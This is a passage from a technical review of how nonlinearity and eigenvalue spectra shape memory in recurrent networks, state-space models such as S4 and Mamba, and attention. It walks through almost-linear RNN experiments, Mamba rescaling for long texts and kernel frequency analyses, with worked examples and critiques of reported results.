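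Hess and colleagues also compared nonlinear networks with linear state-space models that generate in closed loop. On recordings from rodent neurons, the distance between the distributions of generated and real values was 0.68 for the nonlinear network, 6.2 for the linear state-space model and 50.3 for Mamba-2. Mamba-2's generated recordings collapsed to a fixed point, although its short-term forecasts were about as good.

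They blame a mismatch between training and generation. During training, the linear models always receive the true previous value, and correcting this would make their recurrence nonlinear. The comparison shows that a model can predict the next step well without having learned the right closed-loop dynamics. It involves small models of physical and biological systems, so it does not establish that language models have the same problem.

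### "Fixed point" in Fixed-Point RNNs

Papers on parallel solvers often use "fixed point" to mean something other than a resting state. In DEER, the fixed point is the complete, correct sequence of hidden states, which the solver stops changing once it has found it. The hidden state can still change at every time step.

Fixed-Point RNNs, which Movahedi and colleagues designed, use the term in a similar way. Their aim is to get a dense transition matrix from cheap diagonal layers. Within one layer, they repeatedly apply

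$$h_t^{\text{new}} = \Lambda_t h_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + Q_t B_t x_t + (I - Q_t)\,h_t^{\text{old}},$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is diagonal and $Q_t$ mixes the coordinates. When the iterations converge, the old and new values are equal, and rearranging gives

$$h_t = Q_t^{-1}\Lambda_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

In a one-number example with $\Lambda = 0.4$, $Q = 0.5$, no input and a previous state of 1, the solver starts from zero to find the state at the next time step. Its iterations give 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and converge to 0.8, the solver's fixed point. The network's state is then 0.64 at the following time step and 0.512 at the one after that, decaying toward zero, its only resting state.

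With more iterations, the layer behaves more like a dense linear recurrence and handles longer sequences of rearrangements of five objects, but its recurrence is still linear. The name does not mean that the network has several stable states or that fixed-point analysis would explain it.

### What nonlinear training at scale would change

A converged Newton solver gives the same hidden states as stepping through the sequence. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) points out that it therefore also reproduces any undesirable properties of the network. A network trained this way is still an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network, so Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points applies to its recurrence without modification.

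Fixed points would be especially easy to find in the diagonal GRU of Danieli and colleagues. For a given input, each unit's next value depends only on its own previous value, so a plot of one against the other shows every fixed point, and the slope of the curve at each point is the eigenvalue. Unlike a unit in a Mamba layer, a unit in this GRU can have two stable states.

But units that do not interact within a layer cannot form an attractor together the way the units of the sentiment networks did. They influence one another through the feed-forward networks between layers, but those connections still do not contribute to the stack's eigenvalues. Mapping each unit's fixed points would show what that unit can store, but not how the model combines thousands of stored values. The dense nonlinear layer of Mishra and colleagues is closer to the networks that researchers have explained with fixed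 points, though in a hybrid model, attention and other recurrent layers also do part of the computation.

The choice of solver may also affect which dynamics are practical to train. Newton's method works best when nearby states converge. This happens in the one-unit tanh network except near its threshold, so multistability does not rule out the method. A line attractor is harder to train because it needs eigenvalues close to 1, which puts it near the edge of stability. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* reports that parallel Newton methods can work poorly there.

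## Experiments that vary how much of the recurrence is nonlinear

The theorems about state tracking compare fully linear recurrences with fully nonlinear ones. Networks with only some nonlinear units let researchers test how much nonlinearity a task needs and study what the nonlinear units do. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) trained such networks on data ranging from film reviews to rat brain recordings. They also tried a similar experiment on S4 and a linear transformer, and explain why their analysis method does not carry over to those models.

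### The almost-linear network

An *almost-linear recurrent network* (AL-RNN) has $M$ state units, of which only $P$ are nonlinear. Its hidden state $z_t$ follows

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + h,$$

where $s_t$ is the input and $h$ is a constant vector. The function $\Phi$ leaves the first $M-P$ units unchanged and applies the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, to the other $P$. The matrix $W$ connects the units, and the diagonal matrix $A$ gives each nonlinear unit an extra linear connection to itself. With $P = 0$ the recurrence is linear, and with $P = M$ every unit is nonlinear.

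A ReLU unit outputs its value if positive and zero otherwise, so the network follows a single linear rule as long as no nonlinear unit changes sign. The signs of the $P$ units divide the state space into $2^P$ regions. Each region has its own transition matrix, which is $A$ plus $W$ with the columns of the inactive units set to zero.

Brenner and Koppe label each region with $P$ binary digits, using 1 for a positive unit and 0 for a negative one. With two nonlinear units, the regions are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A run of the network might then be recorded as 00, 00, 01, 01, 00, which shows when the dynamics changed.

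Solving a linear equation gives each region's fixed point, and the eigenvalues of the region's matrix apply throughout the region, not only near that point. If the solution lies outside the region, it is not a fixed point of the network, but it still determines how the state moves until the state leaves the region.

Under mild assumptions, each region contains at most one fixed point. Tamura and Tanaka use this to prove that a network with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions, and so at least $\log_2 Q$ nonlinear units. The eight stable states of the three-bit memory would need at least three such units, and all 26 fixed points that Sussillo and Barak found in it would need at least five.

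Brenner and Koppe make the network's output a linear function of its state so that the recurrence has to do the computation. A nonlinear readout could compute the answer from a stored copy of the input, as in the earlier parity example.

### Sentiment and handwritten digits

In the sentiment task, the network read up to 128 words of an IMDB film review. Standard word vectors and a small nonlinear network turned each word into an input for the recurrence. Accuracy with 100 nonlinear units did not differ significantly from accuracy with none ($p = 0.20$). One mode had an eigenvalue close to 1 and accounted for 98% of the variance in the state. Only strongly positive or negative words moved the state much. The original line-attractor study had found the same pattern in nonlinear networks.

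In a footnote, Brenner and Koppe say that they use "line attractor" only in a functional sense. Their linear models have one fixed point and one mode that decays very slowly, not a line of fixed points. This hardly affects accuracy over 128 words, but it means these models have no arrangement of fixed points to map.

The small nonlinear network in front of the recurrence can turn "worst" and "terrible" into similar inputs, which the recurrence then adds up. The result therefore shows only that sentiment classification needs little nonlinearity in the recurrence, and the model as a whole may need more.

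The network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time over 784 steps, and some nonlinearity gave a modest but significant improvement. Each digit ended up in its own group of neighbouring regions. In a network with 50 nonlinear units, on average only about 6% of the units differed from the usual pattern for their digit. The slowest eigenvalues in these regions were all close to 1 but differed slightly, and small differences add up over a long sequence. After 784 steps, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999 keeps 46% of the first pixel's effect, compared with 21% for an eigenvalue of 0.998.

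Brenner and Koppe conclude that memory often relies on slow linear modes, with nonlinear units acting as switches. However, their training method favours slow modes, because it penalises half of the units for having a self-connection that differs from 1 or any connection from other units. This pushes those units towards simply accumulating their input. Finding slow modes is therefore less surprising than it would be without the penalty, although the sentiment network ended up with only one slow mode.

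### Copying after a delay

In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols, each one of four kinds, waits 200 steps and then must reproduce them in order. The table compares networks of 50 units on this task and on two others described below.

| Nonlinear units | Copying: symbols correct | Addition: mean squared error | Context task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0.15 | about 50% |
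| 3 | 92% | 0.0003 | about 95% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.0007 | about 95% |

Guessing would get 25% of the symbols right. A single nonlinear unit was often enough for perfect recall.

In principle, a linear network with only 32 units and a linear readout can also copy perfectly. Each of the four symbols has a ring of eight linear units, and every unit passes its value to the next one at each step. The contents of a ring return to their starting positions every eight steps, so a symbol due 208 steps after it arrived will be back in the right place on time.

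This solution is hard to learn because training has to get the speed of rotation almost exactly right. A mode that is off by 0.01 radians per step will be about 120 degrees out of place after 208 steps. The linear network's low score therefore reflects this difficulty, not a limit on what linear recurrences can do.

Brenner and Koppe examined a network that solved the task with one nonlinear unit. It used different regions for storage and recall. Without input, its state settled into a 100-step cycle, half the length of the delay. The largest eigenvalue was about 0.992 in one region, where the oscillation would die out if the state stayed there, and about 1.005 in the other, where it would grow. The two effects balanced over a full cycle. Each sequence of symbols put the state at a different point on its way into the cycle, and the readout recovered the sequence from the state's position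 at the end of the delay.

That solution depended on the fixed delay. When the delay varied, the state in successful networks still stayed in one region during the delay but moved through several regions during recall.

The poor score with 50 nonlinear units also results from training. A ReLU unit acts as a linear unit if its value stays positive, so a fully nonlinear network can represent anything that a sparsely nonlinear one can. Brenner and Koppe saw units in fully nonlinear networks become closer to linear in this way on the addition task, and link the failures on copying to very large gradients during training.

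Tamura and Tanaka found that networks with just enough nonlinear units for a task also often failed to learn it when trained directly. They had more success when they first trained a larger network and then gradually replaced some of its ReLUs with linear functions. The smallest $P$ that succeeds in a series of training runs may therefore be larger than the number of nonlinear units the task needs.

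### Switching and selecting

In the context task, a cue at the start indicates which of two rules applies. The network then receives 100 pieces of noisy evidence and has to output the answer they favour under the first rule, or the opposite answer under the second. Linear networks stayed at 50% accuracy however many units they had, while a network with one linear and one nonlinear unit reached up to 96%.

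A simple example shows why two units are enough. Let $v$ be the nonlinear unit and $u$ the linear one:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad u_t = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the cue sets $v$ to 10 under one rule and −10 under the other, and the evidence is 1, 2 and −1. Then $v$ ends at 12 or −8. After one more step without input, $u$ is 24 or 0, and the output $u - v - 10$ is 2 or −2, so the same evidence counts in opposite directions under the two rules. In the trained network that Brenner and Koppe analysed, the cue likewise determined the sign of the nonlinear unit, while the linear unit accumulated the evidence.

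The addition task requires a similar choice at individual time steps. The network receives a stream of random numbers and a mask that marks two of them, and it has to output the sum of those two at the end. Brenner and Koppe prove that no linear AL-RNN can do this, because a linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend only on their positions in the sequence. The correct weight for a number is 1 if it is marked and 0 if not, and the marked positions change from trial to trial.

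If the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 1/6, or about 0.167. Both marks fall within the first half of the sequence. With 100 steps, the best linear model adds up 4% of each of the first 50 numbers, which lowers the error only to 0.160. The measured 0.15 ± 0.01 agrees with this.

Two units are again enough for an exact solution. With $m_t = 1$ for a marked number and $m_t = 0$ otherwise, they compute

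$$v_t = x_t + m_t - 1, \qquad u_t = u_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{t-1}).$$

For an unmarked number, $v_t$ is at most zero, so nothing is added to the total $u$. For a marked number, $v_t$ equals $x_t$. The trained networks worked less directly. Their state drifted slowly within one region, and each marked number briefly pushed it into another region, which shifted the drift by the right amount.

The ReLU's output doesn't feed back into the unit it came from in either of these two-unit examples. The addition example applies the ReLU before a linear running total, and the context example applies it after one. Both are small stacks of linear recurrences with layer-wise nonlinearities, so S4 could perform the same computations.

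The AL-RNN with $P = 0$ fails on these tasks because its readout is also linear, so the whole model is linear. Its failure shows that the tasks need some nonlinearity, but not that the nonlinearity has to be in the recurrence. That stronger conclusion needs other results, such as those on state tracking.

### Harder tasks and shared regions

Brenner and Koppe also trained networks on data from a rat that heard sounds with two features, pitch and location. The current rule set which feature determined whether the rat should respond. The networks had to make the same decisions as the rat and reproduce its recorded neural activity. Linear models perform at chance according to the main text, but have an accuracy of about 87% according to the appendix.

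The higher figure fits the errors described in the appendix. The linear models responded to every sound that was low or came from the left, whatever the rule. This strategy is always right in half of the blocks of trials, which used sounds with only one of the two features. In the other blocks, it is right for three of the four possible sounds. If trials are evenly distributed, its overall accuracy is 87.5%.

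In nonlinear models with more than 99% accuracy, 97% of the trials with both features fell into regions that only one of the rules used, compared with 32% in unsuccessful models. The correlation between this separation and accuracy was 0.66. This supports the idea that the regions implement the rules, but it is weaker evidence than changing the regions and observing the effect.

Another experiment trained each network on eleven tasks at once. Some tasks required a response in the direction of a stimulus, and others required a response in the opposite direction. Linear networks solved only two tasks, because they can learn either direction alone but cannot switch between them on instruction. Adding one nonlinear unit improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and the network reused the same boundary between regions for several of them.

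With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did better than both linear and fully nonlinear ones. With 500 examples, the fully nonlinear networks did best. They also became harder to interpret. Related tasks shared regions when a network had two or four nonlinear units, but with 64, each task used almost entirely separate regions, and comparing the binary codes no longer showed which tasks were related.

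Translating commands into actions needed much more nonlinearity. In the SCAN benchmark, a model has to turn a phrase such as "run opposite left after walk right" into the correct series of moves. Brenner and Koppe used one AL-RNN to read the command and another to produce the actions, each with 128 units. The results depended mainly on the network that produced the actions:

| Nonlinear units in the reading network | Nonlinear units in the producing network | Sequences fully correct |
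|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20–30% |
| 0 | 64 | up to 99% |
| any number | 0 | below 80% |
| 32 | 32 | above 99.9% |
| 128 | 128 | about 96% |

In one model with four nonlinear units in the network that produces the actions, a particular unit usually became positive just before the actions moved from one part of a command to the next. The codes can thus show when a network switches between subtasks, even in a fairly complicated computation.

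### Removing the nonlinearity from S4 and a linear transformer

*Efficient “horizon widening” for chatbots* (2026), an announcement from Brenner's own Ernst Strüngmann Institute, presents this research as potentially useful for chatbots. But the AL-RNNs had a single layer and at most 128 units, so they are very different from language models. The paper's closest evidence on modern sequence models is a smaller experiment in the appendix.

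Brenner and Koppe compared three versions of S4 and of a linear transformer. The "fully linear" version had no activation functions. The standard version had one in every layer, with ReLU in the transformer's feed-forward networks and GELU, a smoother alternative, in the S4 blocks. The sparse version had a nonlinear function only after the last layer.

| Model and task | "Fully linear" | Standard | Sparse |
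|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer, copying | slow and variable | intermediate | above 95% |
| Linear transformer, addition error | near $10^{-4}$ | about $10^{-3}$ | near $10^{-4}$ |
| S4, copying | near perfect | near perfect | near perfect |
| S4, addition error | about $10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-3}$ |

On the copying task, the linear transformer, much like the AL-RNN, did better with a little nonlinearity than with none or the usual amount. S4 solved the task in every version, and the sparsely nonlinear version's only advantage was that it learned slightly faster.

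The addition results are puzzling because a truly linear model cannot solve that task. Without activation functions, gates or normalisation, an S4 layer's output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs. Stacking such layers gives another fixed weighted sum of the original inputs, so the weights cannot depend on the mask. The error should therefore stay near 0.16, over a hundred times the error Brenner and Koppe report for S4.

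Four sequences are enough to show the problem. In each, one mark stays on a number that is always 0, and the other mark is at step 10 or step 20. The remaining numbers are the same in all four sequences.

| Number at step 10 | Number at step 20 | Marked step | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Adding the inputs of the top two sequences gives the same result as adding those of the bottom two, so a linear model's outputs for the two pairs must have the same total, even if the model adds a constant. The correct totals are 2 and 0, so at least one of the four outputs must be off by at least 0.5.

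Brenner and Koppe attribute the low error to the models' multi-layer structure, which they argue provides a view of the sequence that a first-order Markovian network lacks. In a first-order Markovian network, the next state depends only on the current state and input. This argument cannot explain the S4 result, because a fully linear S4 stack is also first-order Markovian. The states of all its layers together form one longer state that follows a single linear rule. The proof about fixed weights applies to every linear function of the sequence, whether or not the network is first-order Markovian.

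The linear transformer's success is easier to explain, because linear attention multiplies functions of the input together. Its output is a sum of values $v_i$, each weighted by the product of a key and a query. If each value is the number $x_i$, each key is its mask $m_i$, and the query is always 1, the output is $\sum_i m_i x_i$, the correct answer. If the layer also divides by the sum of the weights, it gives the average of the two marked numbers, and a later linear map can double it. Removing the activation functions between attention layers therefore does not make the model linear.

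S4's recurrence contains no such product, so if the "fully linear" S4 was given the same task, it must have contained some other nonlinearity. The paper does not specify how many layers these models had or whether they used normalisation or gates. One possible source is the gated linear unit that ends an S4 block by default in lrnnx, a library of linear recurrent networks. This unit computes $a \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are linear functions of its input.

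The copy of S4 in another library, popgym, uses both GELU and this gate by default. lrnnx also implements them as separate modules, so someone could remove GELU and keep the gate. The gate would be enough to solve the addition task, because with $a = x_t$ and $b = 20m_t - 10$, it passes more than 99.99% of a marked number and less than 0.01% of an unmarked one, and the next layer can add up the results.

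Normalisation could have a similar effect because it divides a vector by a measure of its size. If an unmarked step produces a very large entry elsewhere in the vector, normalisation shrinks the number at that step to nearly zero.

It is unclear whether the tested models had either component. Running the four sequences above through the "fully linear" model would show whether it was linear. Without that check, we can't tell from the S4 results how well the model works without nonlinearity. The near-perfect copying doesn't show whether the model was nonlinear, since a linear model can also learn to copy.

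### Why the analysis does not carry over

Brenner and Koppe give two reasons why their method does not extend directly to S4 and linear transformers. First, linear recurrence and linear attention are essential to how these models train, so an AL-RNN's recurrence cannot simply replace them. Second, when the nonlinearity is between layers, "the connection to interpretable dynamical objects (fixed points, eigenspectra, flow fields) becomes less clear". A flow field shows the direction the state moves from each point.

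Parallel solvers and hybrid models have already made the training obstacle less serious by making some nonlinear recurrence practical. The weaker connection to dynamical objects follows from the equations, so it would remain even if training were no obstacle. As the derivation for layer stacks showed, changing the functions between time-invariant layers leaves the stack's eigenvalues unchanged.

The two-unit context example illustrates what remains of the method. With the units in the order $(u, v)$, its transition matrices for positive and negative $v$ are

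$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The binary code correctly records which rule the network is following, but the eigenvalues are 0 and 1 under both rules. The rules differ only in the strength of the connection from $v$ to $u$.

Binary codes could therefore still be useful for a stack with ReLUs between its layers. They would record which connections between layers are active at each step. But 24 layers with 1,000 ReLUs each would have $2^{24000}$ possible codes, and the AL-RNN's codes were already hard to interpret with 64 nonlinear units. Smooth functions such as GELU do not divide the state space into exactly linear regions.

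Retraining a model with nonlinear functions in different places can still show where they improve accuracy. In an AL-RNN, the regions and their eigenvalues can then help explain the improvement. For S4 and the linear transformer, Brenner and Koppe have only differences in performance. They can report that the sparse transformer copies better than the standard one, but not how either model stores the eight symbols.

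## What the eigenvalues of trained models predict

The eigenvalues of a trained model's layers can be computed from its weights, and they partly explain how the model stores a sequence. Each layer has to be analyzed separately, because the joint spectrum of a stack ignores the nonlinear functions between layers. Within a layer, the eigenvalues determine how fast the state decays and at what frequencies it oscillates. Several groups have measured these spectra in trained models, and some have changed them to test the effects.

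### From an eigenvalue to a memory length

Take one coordinate of a Mamba state, with $A = -\alpha$. Step $i$ multiplies the old value by the eigenvalue $e^{-\alpha\Delta_i}$, so the fraction of an input from step $j$ that survives at step $t$ is

$$\prod_{i=j+1}^{t} e^{-\alpha\Delta_i} = \exp\Bigl(-\alpha\sum_{i=j+1}^{t}\Delta_i\Bigr).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and filler tokens have a step size of 0.001. Each filler token keeps 99.9% of the state, so 37% is left after 1,000 of them and 13.5% after 2,000. One token with a step size of 3 keeps only 5%, which erases as much as 3,000 filler tokens.

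*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that if a layer's transition matrix is either constant or diagonal, the contribution of input $j$ to output $t$ contains the product of the eigenvalues between them. This does not cover layers such as Gated DeltaNet, whose transition matrices are neither. The eigenvectors of those matrices change from step to step, so multiplying the eigenvalues does not give the fraction of an input that survives.

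*Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) treats each mode of an S4D layer as a filter. A complex eigenvalue $re^{i\theta}$ makes the mode decay at a rate set by $r$ and resonate at the frequency $\theta$. With $r = 0.99$ and $\theta = 2\pi/50$, the mode has a time constant of about 100 tokens and a period of 50, and it amplifies an input with that period by a factor of about 100. With $r = 0.9$, the factor is only 10, and the mode also responds to a wider range of nearby frequencies.

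Doubling the step size $\Delta$ halves both the period and the time constant. Solozabal and colleagues therefore set the initial eigenvalues directly, spacing them evenly around a circle in the complex plane. This let them train a model from scratch on PathX-256, a task with 256 × 256 pixel images that earlier models had learned only after extensive pretraining. The result shows that the initial eigenvalues affect what a model can learn, but it is little evidence of how the trained model works, because the intervention changed only the starting values.

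### Rescaling Mamba's transitions for longer texts

Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models when they tried to explain why Mamba fails on texts much longer than its training texts. In all 48 layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, they found values of $e^{-\alpha}$ near 1 and others near 0. They link the failure to both extremes, since a state with eigenvalues near 1 can grow very large and one with eigenvalues near 0 vanishes. As described earlier, the state norm grows with text length, which fits this account but is only a correlation.

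They then rescaled $A$ in trained models and left the other weights alone. The simplest version applied one constant factor to every layer, without any training. On books of 64,000 tokens, this reduced the Mamba-2 model's perplexity from 1,479 to 13.2, but at 2,000 tokens it raised perplexity from 9.5 to 11.1. This is good causal evidence that the transition values contribute to the failure. The same treatment worked badly on a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, where perplexity fell from 444 to 114 at 64,000 tokens but rose from 9.7 to 44.7 at 2,000.

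A second version used a separate factor for each layer, tuned on 20 texts of the target length. Lu and colleagues compared it with MambaExtend, an earlier method that tunes factors for $\Delta$ instead. The table gives perplexity on books:

| Model | Tokens | Unmodified | $\Delta$ rescaled | $A$ rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | 2,000 | 9.52 | 4.34 | 4.38 |
| | 16,000 | 115.65 | 5.00 | 3.28 |
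| | 64,000 | 1,479.45 | 27.50 | 4.72 |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion | 2,000 | 9.67 | 4.69 | 5.31 |
| | 16,000 | 17.46 | 3.55 | 6.88 |
| | 64,000 | 444.09 | 1,648.0 | 19.13 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 2,000 | 8.66 | 4.25 | 4.44 |
| | 16,000 | 91.43 | 5.25 | 8.94 |
| | 64,000 | 508.88 | 60.00 | 40.00 |

Rescaling $A$ is clearly better for Mamba-2 on long texts. For the two Mamba models, it is worse at 16,000 tokens and better at 64,000.

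The figures at 2,000 tokens are odd because the unmodified models work normally at that length, yet tuning one number per layer on 20 texts roughly halved their perplexity. Either training had left the decay rates far from their best values even for ordinary texts, which would be surprising, or the tuned and untuned figures are not fully comparable. The constant-factor results do not have this problem.

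The comparison between $A$ and $\Delta$ also reflects more than memory length. Mamba's code computes $h_t = e^{-\alpha\Delta_t}h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$, so doubling $\alpha$ or $\Delta_t$ has the same effect on the eigenvalue, but doubling $\Delta_t$ also doubles the input term $\Delta_t B_t x_t$. As explained earlier, when the steps are small, the state settles under constant input at a value that depends on $\alpha$ but hardly on $\Delta$. Rescaling $A$ may therefore work better because it also controls the size of the state.

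A model can reach low perplexity without using distant text, since the last few sentences are often enough to predict the next word. So Lu and colleagues also tested whether models could find a five-digit code hidden in a long text, after training only the scaling factors on texts of 4,096 tokens. Rescaling $A$ worked better for nearly all the Mamba-2 models and the larger Mamba models, while rescaling $\Delta$ worked slightly better for the smaller Mamba models. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 averaged 8.75 unmodified, 13.60 with $\Delta$ rescaled and 14.98 with $A$ rescaled. Most of the difference between the two methods came from two question-answering tasks.

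### Writing attention as a recurrence

To compare these spectra with those of transformers, one needs a transition matrix for attention. The dynamical systems framework of Sieber and colleagues provides it. Attention divides a weighted sum of values by a normaliser $\eta_t$, which for softmax is $\sum_{j\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_j}$. If the weights before division have the form $\phi(q_t)\cdot\psi(k_j)$, the layer is a recurrence:

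$$S_t = \frac{\eta_{t-1}}{\eta_t}\,S_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\eta_t}\,v_t\,\psi(k_t)^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\,\phi(q_t).$$

As in linear attention, the transition matrix is the identity times $\eta_{t-1}/\eta_t$, so each attention head has one eigenvalue per step. A Mamba layer has the same form with a diagonal transition matrix, and S4 has a constant transition matrix.

Linear attention can be written as a recurrence with a finite hidden state, but softmax attention would need an infinite one. The exponential expands into $1 + q\cdot k + (q\cdot k)^2/2 + \cdots$, and each term requires another block of state to store products of key entries. The softmax recurrence is therefore only theoretical, but its eigenvalues are still easy to compute because they depend only on the normalisers.

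However, these eigenvalues do not measure memory in the way that Mamba's do. If three tokens have scalar keys all equal to 1, and queries 0, 3 and 0, the normalisers are 1, $2e^3 \approx 40.2$ and 3, so the eigenvalue is about 0.025 at the second step and 13.4 at the third. At the third step the first token has a weight of exactly 1/3, the same as the other two, even though the eigenvalue of 0.025 suggests almost complete forgetting.

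This happens in every attention layer. The product of the eigenvalues from step $j+1$ to step $t$ is $\eta_j/\eta_t$, and the factor $1/\eta_j$ in the write cancels the numerator. Every earlier token therefore has the same factor $1/\eta_t$, and the tokens' weights differ only in how well each key matches the current query. Sieber and colleagues point out this cancellation and note that it does not occur in Mamba. A near-zero eigenvalue in Mamba erases information permanently, while in attention the next step can completely undo the erasure.

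### Spectra across six architectures

Rickenbach and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the framework, used it to compare six kinds of model. S4 and the linear recurrent unit (LRU) are time-invariant, and Mamba-2 is selective. The other three use softmax attention, linear attention, or "norm attention", whose normaliser is a simple function of the current input.

For the time-invariant models, they read the eigenvalues from the weights. For the other models, they ran batches of 8 to 64 test sequences through the trained model, computed an eigenvalue at every token and averaged the distributions.

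The tasks were classifying images one pixel at a time (CIFAR-10), classifying film reviews one byte at a time (IMDb), evaluating nested operations on lists of digits (ListOps), recalling values paired with given keys (MQAR), and predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles (WikiText). Scores are percentages correct, except for WikiText, where they are perplexities:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | ListOps | MQAR | WikiText |
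|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | < 1.5 | 74.3 |
| LRU | 68.9 | 86.1 | 40.1 | < 1.5 | 60.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 53.9 | > 99 | 40.1 |
| Linear attention | 44.7 | 63.7 | 40.9 | < 1.5 | 39.5 |
| Softmax attention | 32.8 | 62.1 | 39.7 | > 99 | 34.4 |
| Norm attention | 48.7 | 66.4 | 41.5 | < 1.5 | 43.0 |

On the first three tasks, which need long memory, the better models had many eigenvalues near 1 and few near 0. The weakest models on CIFAR-10 had the largest share of eigenvalues below 0.5. On MQAR and WikiText, where a model can discard most of its input, the successful models had more small eigenvalues. Training produced much of this pattern. S4's eigenvalues, for instance, started with magnitudes mostly between 0.5 and 1 and moved close to 1 on every task.

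These are correlations across six architectures that differ in many other ways. S4 and LRU have few eigenvalues near 0 and fail at MQAR, but they also cannot change their transitions in response to the input, which alone makes selective recall difficult. For the three attention models, the cancellation means that a small eigenvalue cannot be interpreted as forgetting, as it usually is. The same caution applies to Olmo-3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, in which Rickenbach and colleagues report selective forgetting in nearly a quarter of the heads in early layers and in more of the heads in deeper layers.

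The histograms also don't show when each eigenvalue occurs. If a Mamba layer stores a name at token 500, an eigenvalue near 0 erases the name if it occurs at token 600 but not if it occurs at token 400, and the histogram can be identical in both cases.

### What changed when they altered the models

Rickenbach and colleagues also retrained the models with several changes. In the most direct one, they computed Mamba-2's transition with a fixed step size, so that only the write to the state depended on the input. All its eigenvalues then stayed near 1, and it performed similarly to S4 on ListOps. Ordinary Mamba-2 was already within two points of S4, so the result mainly shows that ListOps does not need a selective transition.

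Adding a short convolution before each layer moved eigenvalues towards 0, and both softmax attention and Mamba-2 could then solve MQAR with one layer instead of two. The task requires linking each value to the key just before it, and the convolution can help by combining neighbouring tokens. Adding an output gate often moved eigenvalues away from 0, though with softmax attention on ListOps it moved them towards 0. In both experiments, the change in architecture could have improved performance and shifted the spectrum independently, so neither shows that the spectrum caused the improvement.

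They describe a third experiment as steering the spectrum. Replacing the normaliser in norm attention with an exponential gave more small eigenvalues, and a sigmoid kept them near 1. Sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave better results on IMDb and CIFAR-10. But the output of norm attention is

$$o_t = \frac{1}{\eta_t}\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_t),$$

so the normaliser only rescales the output at step $t$. The stored sum never decays, whichever function one chooses. The experiment changed performance, but it did so by changing an output gate, with no effect on how long the layer remembers.

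In a final test, they greyed out pixels in images that a norm-attention model had classified correctly. Greying out pixels with eigenvalues near 1 in the first layer caused about five times as many errors as greying out the same number of pixels with low eigenvalues. The eigenvalues therefore help to find important pixels, but not necessarily by measuring memory, because a low eigenvalue means that the normaliser has just risen, which also makes the layer's output at that pixel smaller.

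### Kernels as filters

For a time-invariant layer, one can study the whole kernel, the list of weights the layer applies to inputs 0, 1, 2 and more steps back. A *low-pass* kernel responds most to slow changes in its input, a *high-pass* kernel to rapid changes, and a *band-pass* kernel to changes within a range of speeds in between.

Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, trained single-layer models to detect security flaws in 22,734 functions from Chromium and the Linux distribution Debian. They placed different components around the same S4D layer and measured the strongest frequency in each trained kernel:

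| Model | Strongest frequency (cycles per token) | Period (tokens) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D alone | 0.18 | 5–6 | 87.02 |
| Depthwise convolution + S4D | 0.086 | 12 | 87.17 |
| Convolution + S4D | 0.14 | 7 | 86.22 |
| State Memory Replay + S4D | 0.02 | 50 | 88.03 |

State Memory Replay multiplies the output of a convolution by the original token vectors. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the method improves performance by letting S4D capture long-range dependencies. The kernels differ, but the link to performance is weak. A convolution without an S4D layer scored 87.66. Because only 9.9% of the functions contain flaws, labelling every function safe would give about 90% accuracy, more than any of the models reached. If the F1 scores are averages weighted by class size, as their match with accuracy suggests, this labelling would score about 85.5.

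In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, the same group (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examined a deeper model, CodeSSM, which has 12 layers and reads source code in both directions. They point out that the strongest frequency can be misleading because a sharp peak may hold little of a kernel's total energy, so they use the strength-weighted average frequency and the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency energy. When they fine-tuned CodeSSM to infer variable types, a task where it did worse than a comparable transformer, the forward kernels of layers 1 and 4 shifted towards higher frequencies. They interpret this as a loss of long-range context.

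However, a kernel's frequency response and its range are separate properties. The low-pass kernel $0.9^k$ falls below 1% after 44 tokens, while the high-pass kernel $(-0.99)^k$ stays above 1% in magnitude for more than 450. A kernel that copies the token from 100 steps back has a flat spectrum, as does one that copies the current token. Whether a kernel is low-pass or high-pass depends heavily on the eigenvalue's angle, whereas memory length depends on its magnitude.

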